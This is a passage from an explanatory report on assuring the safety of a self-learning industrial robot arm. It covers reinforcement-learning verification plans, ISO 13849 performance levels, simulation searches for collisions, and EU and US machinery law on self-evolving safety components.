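| Model learning | The policy, test results and a development log | A record of the reward formula and every policy version |
| Model verification | Results from an independent team | Trials that begin with a hand near the gripper |
| Model deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of errors | Deliveries with the real filter, cameras and tools |

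The biggest change is that Imrie and colleagues replace the datasets with three plans. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so developers can't inspect the data beforehand as they can when training an image classifier. The training plan covers matters such as the simulator and how practice attempts end. The developers use the internal test plan to choose a policy, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they work.

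Data quality still matters, so the simulator has to match the real arm's motion and sensors, cover the situations the arm will meet, and let it practise the rare ones often enough. Safety requirements also have to cover sequences of actions, because a movement that is harmless on its own may be dangerous when it follows another.

The team demonstrated the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. Its reward favoured getting closer to the goal, with penalties for hitting an obstacle or entering a zone that could damage the goods. The independent team tested it from random starting positions and then from positions close to the obstacle:

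| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | Random starts (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the team recommended returning to the planning stage. The example shows the value of testing difficult situations with tests the developers have not seen. The drop in success to 57.6% could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 250 trials is about six percentage points either way. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones is better evidence of a problem.

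The vehicle may have failed even the general tests. The requirement allows at most 20 steps in unsafe zones on each mission, but the team compared that limit with the average across missions. An average of 15.5 steps can include many missions well above 20.

The paper also contains errors that a reviewer of a real safety case should catch. As printed, the reward formula adds 10 points for a collision instead of subtracting them. A formula meant to check that the vehicle reaches its goal in at least 60% of missions refers to collisions instead. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the software used the correct versions.

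The bench arm would need a much stricter requirement than the example's, because a 10% collision rate would mean 96 collisions per shift. The example also ends with one trained policy, whereas the bench arm keeps learning. Verification results apply only to the policy tested, so a safety case for the bench arm would have to rely mainly on evidence about the filter, which stays the same. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding a component that overrides the policy if final-stage tests reveal dangerous behaviour. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

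### Performance levels

If the safety case relies on the filter and the emergency stop, it has to establish how often they fail. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems on machines, grades each safety function by its average rate of dangerous failures:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
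| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the danger. For a function that prevents serious injury to someone who is often within reach, the standard's risk graph gives level d if the person could get out of the way and level e if they could not.

An engineer works out the level a design achieves by considering how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels. Manufacturers have failure data for relays and switches. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard controls errors in it by requiring written specifications, reviews and tests during development.

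A neural network does not fit this method well. Its behaviour comes from training data, so a reviewer can't trace each part of the program to a written requirement. The network can also miss a worker while its hardware works correctly, so the self-tests find no fault. A second network may not help if both learned from similar images, because both could miss the same worker in dark overalls. Rushby notes that engineers are sceptical of claims that different versions of a program fail independently.

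Testing can't easily fill the gap. Suppose workers approach a robot every 12 to 15 minutes, as they did on the Korean motor line, and a network misses one approach in 1,000. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, that is 4,000 to 5,000 failures per million hours, while level d allows no more than one. A developer would need about three million hours of operation without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a network meets level d. That would take 342 years at one station or about four months at a thousand stations running day and night, and retraining the network would restart the count.

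Whether a network needs a performance level depends on what it does. The bench arm's policy doesn't need one if a conventional channel limits the arm's speed and stops it. A learned detector that decides when to stop the arm does need one, and there is no accepted way to assign it.

### Searching simulation for dangerous movements

A simulation can test safeguards against far more human movements than a person could try safely. Choosing these movements at random is inefficient. If one in 100,000 leads to a collision, a tester needs about 300,000 simulations for a 95% chance of finding a collision. A search algorithm can instead start from near misses and alter the movements to bring them closer to a collision.

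*Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Andersson and Kara, 2021), a master's thesis written with the robot maker ABB, used reinforcement learning for this search. The researchers trained an agent to make a simulated person collide with the robot despite the safeguards. The robot, a large industrial arm that needs a long distance to brake, slowed down when the person entered a warning zone and stopped when they entered an inner zone. The researchers restricted how the simulated person could move so that the collisions would resemble those a real person might cause.

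The learner found collisions and dangerous situations in one workstation. The researchers then changed the zones, the robot's path and its speed, and rebuilt a real station with fences, a conveyor and an automated vehicle. They also extended the stop zone over the robot's whole path and plotted routes to a collision from four starting positions. A person can still collide with the arm inside a stop zone if they reach it before it has finished braking.

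However, the method didn't work on similar workstations unless the researchers adjusted its settings again. Training was also unstable, and performance sometimes got worse. A robot that learns on site would therefore need an expert to adjust the search after each new task, which is a serious drawback.

The search is also more informative when it succeeds. A collision in simulation reveals a particular weakness that an engineer can investigate. If the search finds nothing, the safeguards may be good or the learner may have failed, and failure is more likely if the learner is unstable.

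Eder and colleagues suggested testing each learned task in a virtual workplace and transferring it to the real robot only if it passes. They note that this requires accurate models of the robot, the workplace and the people, who differ from one another. For the bench arm, such a test could reject a bad policy before it reached the worker, but the filter would still be necessary.

*Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* describes the reverse approach. The method trains a learner to choose barriers and speed zones for a simulated workstation. The reward prioritises lower risk but also favours short cycle times and a small footprint. An engineer would have to check the resulting design, because a reward that trades injuries off against time can give injuries too little weight.

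### European machinery law

European law treats a learned safety function more strictly than a learned task. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current machinery directive, which dates from 2006, on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions reports that a correction postponed the date from 14 January.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

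The bench arm's delivery policy is meant to move parts, not reduce a risk, so it is not itself a safety function. If a conventional scanner and filter protect the worker, the arm falls outside these categories. A learned detector that stops the arm when someone approaches probably belongs in them. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to keep learning out of the safety system.

The boundary is unclear because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could cover only systems that keep learning in service, or it could also cover a network that learned its behaviour before sale and no longer changes. Intertek, which sells assessments, considers the term broader than many technologists assume.

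The Regulation, as quoted by IBF Solutions, also sets safety requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during learning. A worker could therefore teach the bench arm a new path, but the learning process must not raise the filter's speed limit to an unsafe value.

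Several industry associations asked to postpone the independent assessment of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the European Commission had finished its guidance on the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request. Neither of the Regulation's two amendments up to July 2026 included such a delay. One added emergency procedures, and the other changed how the Regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

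That second amendment is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the ones for the AI Act to show that they comply. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

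Critics and supporters disagree about whether this weakens protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake never engages, and the driver has no record to show what went wrong. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

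There is a gap, but "limbo" overstates it. The high-risk rules for other products in this part of the AI Act also start on 2 August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation will require independent assessment of self-evolving safety components from January 2027. The bigger uncertainty is whether the Commission's new requirements will be as strong as the ones they replace.

Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. The amended AI Act excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation or convenience, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An emergency brake clearly qualifies. The bench arm's policy is harder to classify, because the danger its failure poses to the worker depends on whether the filter still works with the tool in the gripper.

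### The position in the United States

The United States does not require equivalent federal approval before an industrial robot enters service. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, including those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards.

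The national robot standard, R15.06, closely follows ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but the regulator can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. The law has no category for self-evolving safety components and does not require an independent assessment. An employer who lets workers retrain an arm therefore bears much of the responsibility for checking the result.

### Whether retraining requires reassessment

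Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine in service is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires further protection. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The change can be digital, so retraining a robot can count. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

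Applied to the bench arm, the definition gives uneven results:

| Change | Does it increase risk? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm learns a shorter path, and the filter still enforces the correct limits | No | No |
| The arm learns to move at 2 m/s, and the integrator enlarges the scanner's existing stop zone | Yes | Probably not, because nobody adds a guard or device |
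| The arm learns to move at 2 m/s, and the integrator adds a second scanner to the safety system | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer did not foresee the change |
| The worker teaches the arm to carry a screwdriver, and the integrator lowers the filter's speed limit | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason as the larger stop zone |

Retraining can make the arm more dangerous without counting as a substantial modification, because the definition depends partly on how the problem is corrected, and an engineer can often correct a learning robot by changing a setting. Separate EU law still requires the employer to provide safe work equipment, so a check may still be needed even without a substantial modification.

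The definition also depends on what the manufacturer foresaw. A company that sells a robot as able to learn has foreseen that it will change, so retraining may fall outside the definition. But the company's original risk assessment then has to cover what the robot could learn. It needs limits that an assessor can test, such as "the robot will carry blunt objects up to 3 kg at no more than 0.37 m/s near a hand", because "the robot will learn new tasks" is too vague.

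The same statement could be used to determine when the bench arm needs a new assessment. Before releasing a retrained policy, software could compare the tool, the load, the surfaces and the speed limits with those in the assessment. It would release a policy that takes a faster route to the same bin, but if the policy used a screwdriver, the arm would have to wait until someone qualified had assessed the new tool.
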